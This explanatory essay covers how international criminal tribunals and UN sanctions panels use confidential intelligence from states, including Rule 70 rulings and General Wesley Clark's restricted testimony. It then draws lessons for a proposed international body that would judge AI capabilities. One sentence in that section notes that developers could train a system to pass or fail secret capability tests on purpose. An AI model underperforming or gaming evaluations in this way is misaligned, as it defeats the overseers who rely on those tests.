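# Confidential information from states in international tribunals and UN sanctions panels, and its lessons for judging AI capabilities

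## What states share in confidence, and who receives it

International courts and United Nations sanctions bodies investigate war crimes, political killings and breaches of arms embargoes. Governments hold much of the evidence, including intercepted telephone calls, satellite photographs, informants' reports and the minutes of their own meetings. They will often hand over such material only if the recipient promises to keep it secret. But a court must give reasons for its judgment and let the accused answer the case, and a sanctions report that names a company should rest on evidence the company can dispute. Since the 1990s, these bodies have dealt with this conflict by writing rules on who may read the material, how they may use it, and what happens if the government never agrees to release it.

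A *provider* is a state, organisation or person that gives information to an international body in confidence. Most disputes have concerned states, but humanitarian organisations working in war zones are also providers.

### Why a willing state may still refuse

A state may want a prosecution to succeed but still keep its evidence out of court, often to protect its sources and methods, meaning the people and techniques through which it got the information. If it discloses a recording of a single call, the speaker learns which telephone to stop using. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the Security Council created in 1993 to try crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars, considered this problem in *The Prosecutor v. Slobodan Milosevic* (2002), a decision made during the trial of the former Serbian president. The trial judges accepted that states have legitimate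 security concerns, and also cited the safety of individuals, the protection of sources and the success of ongoing operations. They drew on an earlier ruling that compared the tribunal's rules with public interest immunity, a doctrine that lets police in some countries withhold an informer's name, partly for the informer's safety and partly so that informers keep providing information.

Even the fact that a state helped can be sensitive. The dispute in the Milošević trial was about a government official whom the prosecution wanted to call as a witness. The public version of the appeal ruling, the ICTY's *Decision on the Interpretation and Application of Rule 70* (2002), omits that government's name throughout, leaving blanks in its place.

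The information may also belong to an ally. Governments share intelligence on the understanding that the recipient will not pass it on without permission. The treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression, allows for this. When the court requests a document that a member state received in confidence from another government, the member must ask that government for consent. If that government is also a member, it must either consent or undertake to resolve the matter with the court. If it is not a member, it can refuse, and the state holding the document then tells the court that it cannot provide it. The United States, Russia and China are not members, so the exception covers a large share of the world's intelligence.

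A less respectable reason for confidentiality is that the document exposes the state's own conduct. The Institute for War and Peace Reporting described how ICTY judges reportedly kept certain minutes confidential at Serbia's request, under a rule for documents whose disclosure could harm national security. Geoffrey Nice, who led the prosecution of Milošević, told the institute that he had seen no legal reason to protect any part of the minutes and had advised the chief prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, accordingly. Her office answered that only judges could order such protection. Bosnia was then suing Serbia for genocide in another court, which gave Serbia a motive besides national security but does not prove that its security claim was false. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a state is protecting an informer or itself, because the request is worded the same way in both cases.

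What a state shares may also depend on who receives it. *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor, 2024) examines panels of experts, small groups that report to a UN sanctions committee on violations. At least some panels reportedly keep their information on unsophisticated systems, which may make sources unwilling to trust them with sensitive information. The guidelines of certain committees also call for a database that both the panel and the committee can open. All fifteen members of the Security Council sit on each committee, so a state that gives a document to such a panel may in effect be giving it to fifteen governments, some of them hostile. According to the *Compendium* of a 2015 review of UN sanctions, panel members who took part wanted clear, published working methods because governments would then feel safer dealing with the panels and share more.

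A legal duty to cooperate does not remove any of these worries. The tribunal for the Rwandan genocide could call on such a duty, and its appeals judges still described the promise of confidentiality as an incentive for states to fulfil it, in a 2007 ruling quoted in the IRMCT's *Restriction of scope of testimony under Rule 70*. (The IRMCT is the body that took over the remaining work of the Yugoslav and Rwandan tribunals.)

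### The bodies compared

The remaining recipients are two courts and one official. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon tried people for the bombing of 14 February 2005 that killed Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister. It also had jurisdiction over connected attacks but never held a trial for them. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) settles legal disputes between states and has no criminal jurisdiction. The Ombudsperson is an independent official who reviews requests from people and organisations to be removed from the UN sanctions list for ISIL and Al-Qaida.

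| Body | What it decides | About whom | Does the result bind? | Can it compel states? | Who may see secret material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICTY (1993–2017) | Guilt of war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide | Individuals | Yes | In law, by binding orders; it had no force of its own to carry them out | The prosecutor; the judges and the accused once the provider agrees to its use as evidence |
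| ICC | Guilt of the gravest international crimes | Individuals | Yes, with sentences up to life | Members must cooperate, with an exception for national security; the court can report a breach | The prosecutor; others with the provider's consent or on terms agreed with the state |
| Special Tribunal for Lebanon (2009–2023) | Guilt for the Hariri bombing; its jurisdiction also covered connected attacks | Individuals | Yes | Lebanon had to cooperate; other states did not | The party holding it; in some cases a pre-trial judge or a special counsel acceptable to the provider |
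| ICJ | Legal disputes; also advisory opinions | States | Judgments bind the states in the case; advisory opinions do not | It can call for documents and formally note a refusal | Normally the judges and both states, since each side receives what the other files |
| UN panels of experts | Whether someone has broken sanctions, as a finding in a report | States, companies, armed groups, individuals | No | No | The experts; sometimes the sanctions committee |
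| Ombudsperson | Whether to recommend that a name stay on the list or come off | Listed people and organisations | Not in itself; the committee or the Security Council can overrule it | No | The Ombudsperson, if the state agrees; not the person on the list |

Providers have so much bargaining power because each of these bodies depends largely on what governments choose to give (see the column on compulsion). Chaumette, who studied the orders that the ICTY could address to states and witnesses, concludes that the tribunal had no efficient way to force anyone to produce evidence. Panels of experts cannot issue subpoenas, which are formal orders to testify or hand over documents. According to Kapoor, the panel on North Korea reported in 2016 that about 40 percent of its requests to governments had gone unanswered.

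A finding can harm a state even if it is not legally binding. In 2012 a panel's report accused Rwanda of breaking an arms embargo, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Union suspended aid. Governments that deny an allegation therefore have reason to demand the evidence behind it, even when no court is involved.

### Terms

*Disclosure* is the duty to show material to the other side before or during a case. For example, an ICC prosecutor who intends to rely on a satellite photograph at the hearing to confirm the charges must tell the accused about it beforehand. The duty also covers material that the prosecution does not intend to use, including, according to Tochilovsky (2007), documents and photographs it holds that matter to the preparation of the defence. Tochilovsky advises investigators to plan for disclosure from the start, which is sensible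 because a promise of secrecy to a provider and a duty of disclosure to the accused can cover the same document.

They conflict most sharply over *exculpatory material*, which tends to show innocence, lessen guilt or weaken the prosecution's evidence. An example would be an intercepted call in which a different commander gives the order that the accused is charged with giving.

A hearing *in camera* is closed to the public. When the ICTY tried Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, the judges let one witness testify in closed session, with a representative of the government concerned in the room. The defence could still question that witness, within limits. An *ex parte* proceeding, in which only one side is present or informed, is much more restrictive. At the Lebanon tribunal, the prosecutor could ask a pre-trial judge, without the defence present, for permission to withhold information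 that concerned a state's security. This hearing was also in camera, as the tribunal's president explains in his memorandum on the *Rules of Procedure and Evidence* (2009).

*Provider consent* is the rule that a body may pass on information given in confidence, or use it openly, only if the provider agrees. The rule still applies when someone seeks the information for another trial. Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of staff of the Yugoslav army, sought access to confidential files from the case of another accused. In 2009 the appeals judges restated that he could not receive material under Rule 70, the ICTY's rule on confidential information, without the provider's agreement. The IRMCT's *Rule 70 material* reproduces the passage. Under the ICC treaty, a state can give the prosecutor a document solely as a lead to other evidence and later consent to its use in court, either on its own initiative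 or at the prosecutor's request. CJAD's *Confidentiality re documents and information*, an entry in a database on cooperation with the ICC, sets out the provision.

### How sure a body must be

A standard of proof is how certain a body must be before it may find a fact. Criminal courts use the highest standard, proof *beyond reasonable doubt*, and the ICC may convict only if that standard is met. Under the practical test in the president's memorandum on the *Rules of Procedure and Evidence*, guilt must be the only reasonable conclusion. If the evidence allows another reasonable explanation, the court must acquit, however likely guilt may seem.

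The *balance of probabilities* standard counts a fact as proved if it is more likely true than not. Civil courts in the English tradition ordinarily use this standard, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. Criminal tribunals also use it for side issues. For example, a party at the Lebanon tribunal that wanted the pre-trial judge to collect evidence for it had to show, by this standard, that it could not collect the evidence itself. UN panels have no fixed standard, though one writer Kapoor cites places their practice near this level.

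*Reasonable grounds* to believe something is a lower threshold, met when the evidence would lead a sensible person to the belief, even if other explanations remain possible. ICC judges need reasonable grounds to issue an arrest warrant, the higher standard of "substantial grounds" to send the accused to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The rules on the form of the evidence also become stricter at each stage. The request for a warrant need only summarize the evidence. At the hearing on the charges, the prosecutor may rely on documents and summaries without calling the witnesses. At the end of the trial, the judges may base their decision only on evidence that the parties submitted and discussed before them, so they cannot rely on a file that only the prosecutor has read.

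The ICJ and the Ombudsperson are harder to place on this scale. The ICJ's statute sets no general standard of proof, but in the Bosnian genocide case the court asked for "fully conclusive" evidence because the charge was so grave. The Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough information to provide a reasonable and credible basis for keeping a name on the list.

Because of these differences, withholding evidence matters more in some proceedings than in others. Suppose a customs record shows a company shipping machine parts to a country under embargo, and a trader claims the parts were for missiles. An intelligence service also has a recording of the company's manager discussing missiles, but will not release it. The customs record and the trader's claim may well be enough to establish reasonable grounds, and perhaps to meet the balance of probabilities. A criminal court would want the recording,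 and without it might have to acquit a guilty manager.

### A body to judge AI capabilities

An AI capability body would be an international body that decides whether an AI system has reached a capability to which states have attached consequences. For example, governments might agree that a developer must stop training any system that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. To decide whether a particular system can do this, the body would need some evidence that governments and companies do not want to publish. A state may know what a rival's system can do only because it has an informant in the company, or because an ally told it. It may also prefer to keep quiet about a system built on its own territory. The test questions would need to stay secret too, because a developer who knows them in advance can train a system to pass or to fail on purpose. But a developer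 facing a ban, or a government supporting that developer, would ask to see those questions and the system's answers before accepting the verdict.

Such a body would have to settle four questions that the tribunals and sanctions bodies have already faced. How may it use information it cannot disclose? Who decides whether secrecy is justified, the state that claims it or the body that needs the evidence? What happens to the case if the material stays secret? How can the accused answer an allegation without seeing all the evidence for it?

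## Using secret information only to find other evidence

An investigator who may not show a document to anyone can still act on it. If a confidential report mentions a warehouse, investigators can visit it and talk to the people who worked there. *Lead-only information* is information that investigators may use to find other evidence but may not present as evidence. The provider keeps its secret, and the court receives evidence that both sides can examine. Rule 70(B) of the ICTY and Article 54(3)(e) of the ICC treaty set out this arrangement.

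### The two texts

Rule 70(B) covers information that a provider gave the prosecutor "on a confidential basis" and that "has been used solely for the purpose of generating new evidence". The prosecutor may not reveal the information or its origin unless the provider consents. Even with consent, the prosecutor must show the information to the accused before using it in court.

Article 54(3)(e) allows the prosecutor to agree, at any stage of the proceedings, to keep documents or information secret if he obtains them on condition of confidentiality "and solely for the purpose of generating new evidence". Here too, the provider can release him from the promise. Rule 70 influenced the article's drafting, as the appeals judges acknowledged in the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2008), a ruling in the trial of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga.

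Both texts refer to generating new evidence, but in Rule 70(B) the phrase describes what the prosecutor has done with the information, and in Article 54(3)(e) it describes why he obtained it. Suppose a government offers a military order that the prosecutor already intends to show at trial, and he promises secrecy to get it as fast as possible. Under Article 54(3)(e) he should not make the promise, because finding other evidence is not his only purpose. Rule 70(B) still covers the order as long as he has used it only as a lead, even if he planned to show it at trial later.

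The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court argued for a looser reading, in which the article only limits what he may do without asking the provider again. The appeals judges disagreed and held that he may rely on the article only to generate new evidence. They also accepted that a prosecutor who receives a document may be unable to predict how he will use it. This is a weakness in a test that depends on his purpose when he receives it.

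### How Rule 70 grew

The ICTY's judges wrote their own rules and adopted them in February 1994. At first, Rule 70 protected only the internal papers of the prosecution and the defence. Richard Goldstone took office as prosecutor on 15 August, and the judges added paragraph (B) to the rule on 4 October, before he had submitted any indictments. The ICTY's *Report of the International Tribunal* (1995) says the prosecutor suggested the change in order to protect the sources of confidential information.

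He had good reason to want it, because the ongoing war made it hard to question witnesses and work in the field. According to the same report, the authorities in Belgrade and the Bosnian Serb administration in Pale cooperated poorly. Foreign governments and relief organisations could see things his investigators could not. In early 1995 he set up a unit to analyse the intelligence and other information his office received.

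In October 1995 the judges added most of the other paragraphs, which limit what judges may demand from a provider that agrees to let its information into court. In July 1997 they extended the rule to information given to the defence. The defence must ask the court for permission before it promises secrecy, while a prosecutor can promise it without asking. In the Naser Orić case in 2004, appeals judges rejected a reading that required the defence to hold the information before asking. That reading would have made the permission useless, because a provider wants the promise before it hands anything over. The IRMCT's collection of rulings, *Disclosure under Rule 70*, includes this decision.

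The provider gets a veto, guaranteed in advance, and the tribunal gets leads that it would otherwise never receive. ICTY trial judges wrote in May 2002 that without such guarantees it was "almost impossible to envisage" the tribunal doing its work, and the appeals judges later quoted this with approval. Weaker protections were available. Under another rule, the prosecutor could ask the judges for permission to withhold material that affected a state's security, but the provider had to wait for their answer. The judges could also close the courtroom, but in one ICTY case prosecutors complained that two members of a humanitarian organisation had spoken in closed session on 23 June 1997 and that a Zagreb newspaper had published their statements the next day. After that, an organisation with staff in the region might well prefer a promise that nobody outside the prosecutor's office would see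 its information.

### From an intercept to an exhibit

Suppose a government's listening post records an officer telling a driver to take two excavators to a quarry north of a village. The government gives the prosecutor a transcript in confidence. An analyst notes who supplied it, when, and on what terms, and stores the transcript apart from material that prosecutors expect to disclose.

Investigators then compare the location with maps and refugees' statements, and visit the quarry. They find disturbed earth, exhume bodies, collect cartridge cases and photograph each step. Pathologists establish how the victims died. Villagers say which army unit closed the road that week. The investigators note who found each item, where and when, so that the record of the evidence starts at the quarry rather than with the transcript.

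At trial, the prosecution presents the exhumation report and the photographs and calls the villagers as witnesses. The accused can question the pathologist and hire another. The judges never see the transcript and cannot rely on it, so the verdict does not depend on whether the government misheard the call or even invented it.

But the quarry does not prove everything the transcript would have. It shows that people were killed and that someone buried them with heavy machinery, while the transcript records a particular officer giving an order. To convict the officer, the prosecution still needs other evidence connecting him to the excavators, such as the driver's testimony or a fuel log.

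### The Milošević decisions

In the Milošević trial, the prosecution wanted to call an official of an unnamed government, which set conditions for his testimony. Its representatives would sit in the courtroom, and the prosecution's questions would follow an outline the government had approved. In May 2002 the prosecutors asked the judges to order these measures under Rule 70.

The trial judges found no settled practice to follow. In 1997, the judges trying Tihomir Blaškić had applied the rule to a similar witness. In 1999, judges in another case doubted that the rule applied but granted much the same protection. In May 2002, another group of judges held that all the rule's protections, even those for evidence given in court, covered only information used solely to generate new evidence.

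The judges in the Milošević trial took that strict view on 25 July 2002, ruling that Rule 70 did not cover the official's evidence. They were not satisfied that the government had provided it to let the prosecutor pursue lines of inquiry, or solely to generate new evidence. The ICTY's *Public Version of the Confidential Decision on the Prosecution's Motion* (2002) summarizes their three reasons: the government had supplied a witness rather than information, the prosecution could have found him without help, and he only corroborated evidence the prosecution already had. A lawyer assisting the court had also warned against letting an outsider use Rule 70 to control what evidence a trial admits.

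Even so, the judges ordered nearly everything the government wanted. The prosecution had to leave confidential matters out of its questions, the accused could not go beyond the subjects it raised, and two government representatives could attend. The government still asked for a review. It objected that the judges had not heard it, and that their reasoning put at risk every document and witness it had already provided under Rule 70 and would make the rule "a dead letter". It did not claim that the measures were inadequate for this witness. The prosecution also appealed, pointing out that the substitute order, unlike Rule 70, still allowed the judges to demand more evidence from the provider.

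On 23 October 2002 the ICTY appeals judges reversed the ruling. The trial judges had asked why the government gave the information, but Rule 70(B) refers only to how the prosecutor has used it. The appeals judges relied on that wording to hold that the provider's state of mind is irrelevant. Their test is also easier to apply. A government may hand over a file to help find a grave, to embarrass a rival and to please an ally, and no court could easily work out which motive mattered most, whereas the prosecutor's office can at least keep a record of what it did with the file.

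The appeals judges then considered paragraphs (C) and (D), which protect a provider after it has agreed to let its information into court. The trial judges had applied these paragraphs only to information used solely as a lead. Information presented in evidence is no longer used solely as a lead, so on that reading the two paragraphs could never apply. The appeals judges concluded that both paragraphs cover any information given in confidence. The test of sole use matters only under paragraph (B), while the information is still out of court.

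They also rejected the three reasons about the witness. Testimony is information, and paragraph (C) mentions it explicitly. When a government makes a knowledgeable person available in confidence, the rule protects what that person says as well as his identity. Whether the prosecutor could have found him on her own is hypothetical and does not change how she did find him. A statement given in confidence stays confidential even if it agrees with evidence the prosecutor already has.

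The prosecution argued that judges could not check whether information fell under the rule, because only the prosecutor and the provider could say whether it did. The government itself did not go that far. The ICTY appeals judges held that trial judges may check only the objective question of whether the provider gave the information in confidence. To do so, judges may look at the information itself, check a document for a marking, ask the provider to confirm, or accept the prosecutor's word. If in doubt, they should ask the prosecutor and the provider for evidence and let the provider make written submissions.

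Trial judges may not ask whether the information deserved to be secret. The Blaškić judges had already taken this position in 1997, in the ICTY's *Decision of Trial Chamber I on the Prosecutors Motion for Video Deposition*. The witness had published a book, and the defence argued that nothing he knew could still be confidential. The judges replied that he had seen classified cables that were not in the book, and that the provider was "the sole judge" of what had to stay confidential. According to the IRMCT, the judges in the 2019 appeal of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, confirmed that Rule 70 does not require providers to substantiate their concerns.

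The appeals judges in the Milošević case recognized that prosecutors and providers might abuse such a generous rule, and named two safeguards. One is the narrow check on whether the provider gave the information in confidence. The other is the judges' power, which paragraph (G) preserves, to exclude evidence if the need for a fair trial substantially outweighs its value as proof. Neither safeguard does much to prevent abuse when the information is used only as a lead. The prosecutor's word may be enough to pass the check, and judges cannot exclude a document that nobody has offered as evidence. They could exclude evidence that investigators found by using the document, but only if they had reason to suspect that the secret lead had made the trial unfair.

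Other judges still adopted the same reading. The Special Court for Sierra Leone's *Decision on Prosecution Appeal Against Decision on Oral Application for Witness TF1-150* (2006) concerned a UN human rights officer whom the prosecution wanted to protect from naming his informants. The trial judges had found that Rule 70 did not apply, partly because the prosecution had not shown that it held the initial information. The appeals judges reversed them, followed the Milošević decision, and added that a prosecutor's assertion of confidentiality would normally be enough.

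### Where the method comes under strain

Sometimes a secret lead only confirms what investigators already believe. Suppose two survivors have described the quarry before investigators receive the transcript. Under the Milošević decision, the transcript stays protected even if it agrees with them. But investigators who have read it will trust the survivors more, and may not look for a third witness. The judges will have only the two survivors' accounts, and may have doubts that the prosecutor does not. A careful prosecutor would therefore ask a colleague who has not read the transcript whether the rest of the evidence is strong enough.

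A more serious danger is that the lead directs investigators towards one suspect and away from another. Suppose the government has separate recordings of an enemy commander and an allied commander discussing the quarry, and passes on only the recording of the enemy commander. Investigators interview his drivers, search his headquarters and build a sound case against him. All the evidence they show in court is genuine and he can challenge it, but neither he nor the judges can see that the government influenced the choice of suspect. The risk is greatest at the start of an investigation. In the Congo investigation that led to Lubanga's trial, the ICC prosecutor said he needed confidential material to focus his work, and much of it arrived before he had selected any cases.

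The narrow check under Rule 70 cannot reveal this problem, because the government did give the recording in confidence. The ICC treaty requires the prosecutor to investigate circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt, which helps if he takes the duty seriously. In the quarry case, he would need to find out which other units had excavators nearby, even though the transcript names only one officer. Investigators can also ask a second provider with different allies, but neither step can fully correct for a recording they do not know exists.

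New evidence may also reveal the source. The Blaškić judges held that Rule 70 normally protects only the initial information, not what investigators find with its help. They made an exception for new evidence so closely connected to the original that it would identify the source. Such evidence gets the same protection, and the ICTY judges must make sure that the protection respects the rights of the defence. The exception is logical, but it can defeat the purpose of the lead, because the prosecutor then needs the provider's consent to use the new evidence too.

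A court ruling may also come too late to protect the source. If only the officer and the driver knew about the quarry, the officer will suspect the driver or a tapped telephone as soon as investigators start digging. The investigators can reduce this risk by surveying several quarries, or by waiting until a villager mentions the right one. They should tell the provider their plan before anyone visits the site, because the provider knows better than they do how many people shared the secret.

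Finally, investigators may find no other evidence. Someone may have moved the bodies, or the driver may be dead and the fuel logs burned. The prosecutor still can't use the transcript as evidence without the government's consent. The government might consent years later, once the war is over and it has closed the listening post, or it might offer an official to testify in place of the recording. If it refuses, the prosecutor has to drop the allegation against the officer, even if everyone in the office is convinced from the transcript that he gave the order.

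## Evidence that a state allows on conditions

A government may let an official testify but limit what anyone can ask him. Three paragraphs of Rule 70 govern such testimony.

Paragraph (C) applies once the provider has consented and the prosecutor has chosen to present the material. The judges then cannot order either side to produce anything else that came from the same provider, or summon the provider to explain it. Suppose a government releases the first page of a ten-page intelligence report. The judges may suspect that the second page changes the meaning of the first, but they cannot order the prosecutor to hand it over.

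Under paragraph (D), the judges cannot compel a witness from the provider to answer a question about the information or its origin if the witness declines on grounds of confidentiality. Both paragraphs appear in the ICTY's *Deuxième décision relative à la demande d'autorisation de modifier la liste* (2007).

Paragraph (G) lets the judges exclude evidence if the need for a fair trial substantially outweighs the evidence's value, but it does not let them make the provider release more. They can hear the evidence as offered, give it less weight, or do without it.

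### Clark at the Milošević trial

General Wesley Clark commanded NATO's forces during the 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. He had also negotiated face to face with Milošević in 1995 and 1998. The tribunal later revealed that he was the unnamed official in the 2002 rulings on Rule 70.

On 10 October 2003 the prosecution and the United States agreed on terms for his testimony, and the prosecution asked the judges to approve them. The ICTY's *Decision on Prosecution's Application for a Witness Pursuant to Rule 70 (B)* (2003) lists the requests and the judges' answers.

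| What the United States wanted | What the judges ordered on 30 October 2003 |
|---|---|
| Protection under Rule 70(C) and (D) for the whole testimony | Yes |
| Two government representatives in the courtroom | Yes |
| A closed session for seven paragraphs of a written summary of his evidence | Yes |
| Power for Clark or the representatives to require more closed sessions | No, only a right to request them |
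| An empty public gallery, and a 48-hour delay before broadcast (the usual delay was 30 minutes) so that the government could review the transcript | Yes, but the judges would decide on any cuts |
| Prosecution questions only on the contents of the summary | Yes |
| No questions from the accused beyond the subjects the prosecution raised, unless the government agreed beforehand | Questions only on the contents of the summary, unless the government agreed beforehand |

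Milošević was defending himself, so the judges had arranged for three lawyers to serve as *amici curiae*, or friends of the court. *The anatomy of the Milošević trial (2001–2006)* (Abtahi and Dawson, 2016) describes them as stand-by defence counsel in practice. The amici objected to the terms even though they had not yet seen the summary, which the prosecution had shown only to the judges. They argued that closed sessions should protect only what was truly confidential, and that the procedure might let a government interfere in the trial. They suggested that the United States could instead send officials to the courtroom with authority to decide on each problem as it came up.

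The judges kept the final decision on closed sessions and cuts, but they let the government decide whether the accused could go beyond the summary. According to the ICTY press release *General Wesley Clark to Testify in the Milosevic Trial* (2003), the 2002 appeal ruling bound the judges and gave the provider of the information a right to impose certain conditions. Their decision mentions paragraph (G) but does not explain why the limits on questioning were fair. The terms stayed secret until 17 November, when the judges published them because Clark had already said publicly that he would testify.

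Clark gave evidence on 15 and 16 December. Much depended on his word, as the transcript of the first day, the ICTY's *Prosecutor vs. Slobodan Milošević* (2003), shows. He said that in August 1995, a month after Bosnian Serb forces had killed thousands of Muslims at Srebrenica, he asked Milošević why he had allowed General Ratko Mladić to kill all those people if Milošević had so much influence over the Bosnian Serbs. According to Clark, Milošević replied that he had warned Mladić not to do it, but Mladić had not listened. Clark took this to mean that Milošević had known in advance. RFE/RL's *Bosnia* (2003) reported that prosecutors considered this the most direct evidence so far linking Milošević to the massacre. The only other person Clark placed in the conversation, the American official Joseph Kruzel, had since died.

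The defence therefore had good reason to test Clark's credibility. Under the tribunal's ordinary rules, the accused may question a witness about the evidence he has given, his credibility, and anything he knows that supports the accused's case. But Judge Richard May told Milošević that he could ask only about the evidence Clark had given, which was narrower than the October order, which had allowed questions on the whole summary. The judge gave Milošević two and a half hours, with more if he used the time well.

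Milošević began with a passage in Clark's book on whether NATO's campaign could be called a war, then asked about a magazine interview in which, he said, Clark had called the war technically illegal. May stopped him both times. Milošević asked whether he could put any question at all about the war Clark had commanded. May said no and told him to raise those matters with other witnesses if they were relevant, and Milošević called the trial a farce.

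The tribunal did allow some questions about credibility. Milošević claimed that Clark had once boasted of a close friendship with President Clinton. After some hesitation, Judge May let Clark answer, and Clark denied it. Milošević could also use passages of the book about the same events as the testimony.

The United States was not responsible for all of these limits. The prosecutor Geoffrey Nice said he had discussed the book with American government lawyers the day before. They had considered having the judges admit the whole book and letting Clark answer questions on anything in it. But the prosecution relied on only about 40 of its 400 pages, and the judges refused to admit any of it. May also warned the prosecution that the paragraphs of Clark's statement about the war would allow wider questioning, and Nice dropped most of them. So the judges may have restricted Milošević's questioning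 more than the United States would have insisted on.

The secrecy measures mattered less than the limits on questions. On the second morning, Nice said on the record that no provider had asked for cuts to the first day's testimony (ICTY transcript, 2003).

Steven Kay and Gillian Higgins, the lawyers whom the judges later assigned to Milošević, wanted to recall Clark. They argued that the prosecution and the American government had arranged his appearance so that "only issues in support of the prosecution's case could be adduced", the IWPR reported. They wanted Milošević to ask him whether NATO had worked with the Kosovo Liberation Army, an Albanian guerrilla force, and whether NATO's bombs had caused casualties and refugee movements that others later blamed on Yugoslavia. Milošević died in 2006, before the judges reached a verdict, so we don't know how much they would have relied on Clark's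 testimony.

### Clark and the Milutinović trial

Six other Serbian and Yugoslav officials went on trial in July 2006 for crimes in Kosovo. They included Milan Milutinović, a former president of Serbia; Nikola Šainović, a former deputy prime minister; and General Dragoljub Ojdanić. In 2003 Clark had described a meeting at which Ojdanić cleared every answer with Šainović first. Ojdanić and Šainović now had a strong interest in questioning Clark.

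The prosecution asked to add Clark to its witness list on 15 December 2006, two days after the United States authorized his testimony. The trial judges accepted that he had relevant evidence but declined to decide until they knew the conditions on his testimony. The ICTY's *Decision on Prosecution Motion for Leave to Amend Its Rule 65 ter* (2007) explains that they wanted to consider all the circumstances together because the prosecution's case was already well advanced. The prosecution replied that the 2003 terms would apply again, narrowed to events in Kosovo.

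The defence called these terms illogical. For eight years Clark had answered questions from journalists, promoted his book, and held daily press conferences while running for president. The defence argued that its lawyers should be able to question him as freely as reporters and voters could.

Ojdanić's lawyers also complained that once the judges admitted Clark as a witness, they might have no time left to find wartime documents to check his memory against. They had asked NATO and the United States for such documents, but the Americans answered that the request was premature because Clark was not yet on the witness list. The lawyers could not ask for a court order until they had exhausted voluntary requests.

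The judges refused to add Clark as a witness on 16 February 2007. They objected to the limit on the defence's questions and to its having to ask the United States for permission to go further. The ICTY's *Décision relative à l'appel interlocutoire interjeté contre la deuxième décision* (2007) quotes their reasons. The defence could not expose contradictions between Clark's testimony and his statements on other subjects, or use him to support its own case. To get permission, it would have to reveal its strategy. The judges added that a trial must also look fair. They thought any neutral observer would find it unfair to let one side in a war control the questioning of its own commander when he testified against men from the other side.

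On appeal, the prosecution argued that the judges had only speculated about harm. Clark had not yet declined to answer any questions, and the defence was still negotiating with the United States over a wider range of subjects. The prosecution said paragraph (G) required the judges to hear him and see what the conditions had prevented before deciding whether to discard his testimony or give it less weight. It cited an earlier ruling in the trial of Milan Martić, in which the appeals judges had said that the fairness of a limit on questioning depends on the proceedings as a whole.

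The appeals judges disagreed on 20 April 2007. They held that the protections in paragraphs (C) and (D) apply only after the trial judges have decided to admit the testimony. In deciding, the trial judges may consider whether the conditions would make the trial unfair, and they do not have to wait until it becomes unfair. Respect for states' interests does not override the judges' control of the trial, according to the IRMCT's *Interaction between Rules 89(D) and 70(G)*. The Martić ruling did not help the prosecution, because the judges in that case had already admitted the testimony when the witness died partway through the defence's questioning.

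According to the IRMCT, the judges also said that the requirement to seek permission was harmful because it would give Clark a chance to prepare. If the defence asked to raise a new subject, the United States would have to tell him that he could discuss it. A lawyer who confronts a witness with a contradiction loses much of the benefit if the witness hears about it a week earlier.

The appeals judges dismissed the appeal, and four days later the prosecution told the court that it would no longer try to call Clark. The defence avoided an unfair restriction, but the court did not hear his first-hand account of negotiations with several of the people involved.

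Clark's conditions were much the same in both trials, so the different results came mainly from how the judges understood their powers. The judges in 2003 believed that the appeal ruling obliged them to accept the terms, while those in 2007 treated the terms as one factor in deciding whether to hear him. The 2007 reading gives paragraph (G) practical effect but does not ban such conditions. The appeals judges asked only whether the trial judges had made a clear error, so another panel might lawfully accept similar terms. The judges in the Martić trial had accepted a provider's restrictions that the Milutinović judges had rejected in 2006 when dealing with witnesses other than Clark.

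### The unnamed informants in Sierra Leone

The UN officer in the Sierra Leone case wanted to withhold only his informants' names. He had worked in the country from 1998 to 2001, collecting accounts of abuses from people he had promised confidentiality. The UN waived his immunity so that he could testify against three men accused of crimes in the civil war, on condition that he spoke in closed session.

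A majority of the trial judges, with Justice Doherty dissenting, refused to guarantee that the officer could withhold his informants' names. They thought Rule 70(D) protected only the original source, and the officer had only heard the information from others. They also believed that a closed session would protect the informants well enough, and that the accused's right to a fair trial mattered more. The defence had argued that nobody could judge an informant's story without knowing who had told it.

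The appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone reversed the trial judges in May 2006, holding that a provider of information need not be its original source. A provider often gathers small pieces of information from many people in a community, and paragraph (D) lets him keep his promises to them. A closed session was not enough, because the officer had to promise anonymity in the field, years before he could know whether a court would close the hearing. All five judges agreed on the result, and Justice Geoffrey Robertson wrote a separate concurring opinion.

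Three outside bodies had made submissions. Human Rights Watch and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights both argued that judges could remedy unfairness by giving less weight to a statement if they did not know its source. The High Commissioner would also have made an exception to the officer's protection for exculpatory evidence. Amnesty International argued that only the informant could release the officer from his promise. The appeals judges decided the case on Rule 70 and did not create a special privilege for human rights workers. They relied on the trial judges' duty to assess the evidence as a whole and on their power to exclude it.

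Their rules had no equivalent of paragraph (G). They relied instead on a rule barring evidence that would bring the administration of justice "into serious disrepute", which they considered wide enough. This test seems harder for an accused to meet, since evidence can be unfair to him without disgracing the court.

### Whether partial testimony misleads

Every party calls witnesses who help its case and asks them about the helpful parts. Courts tolerate this because the other side can ask about the rest. If the provider decides which subjects witnesses can be asked about, it can exclude the ones that embarrass it, and under paragraph (C) the judges cannot order more of its material to make up for what is missing.

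Clark's testimony about the spring of 1999 shows the danger. He told the court that the Yugoslav build-up fitted a rumoured plan for large-scale ethnic cleansing in Kosovo. Milošević answered that NATO's bombs had driven people out. Clark had commanded the bombing campaign and was unusually well placed to say what NATO knew about civilians fleeing it, but Milošević could not ask him. Clark also attributed some of his knowledge of the Yugoslav and Bosnian Serb armies to "electronic evidence" and "reliable sources". Paragraph (D) would have let him refuse to say what these were.

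Defenders of conditional testimony reply that judges are professionals who can discount a one-sided account, and that the accused can call other witnesses. The prosecution made the first point about Clark in 2007. The argument is reasonably strong for the UN officer in Sierra Leone. The judges know that only the informants' names are missing, and the defence can still ask where the officer was, how he took notes and whether he checked one account against another. The judges can then give little weight to a serious accusation that comes from a single unnamed person.

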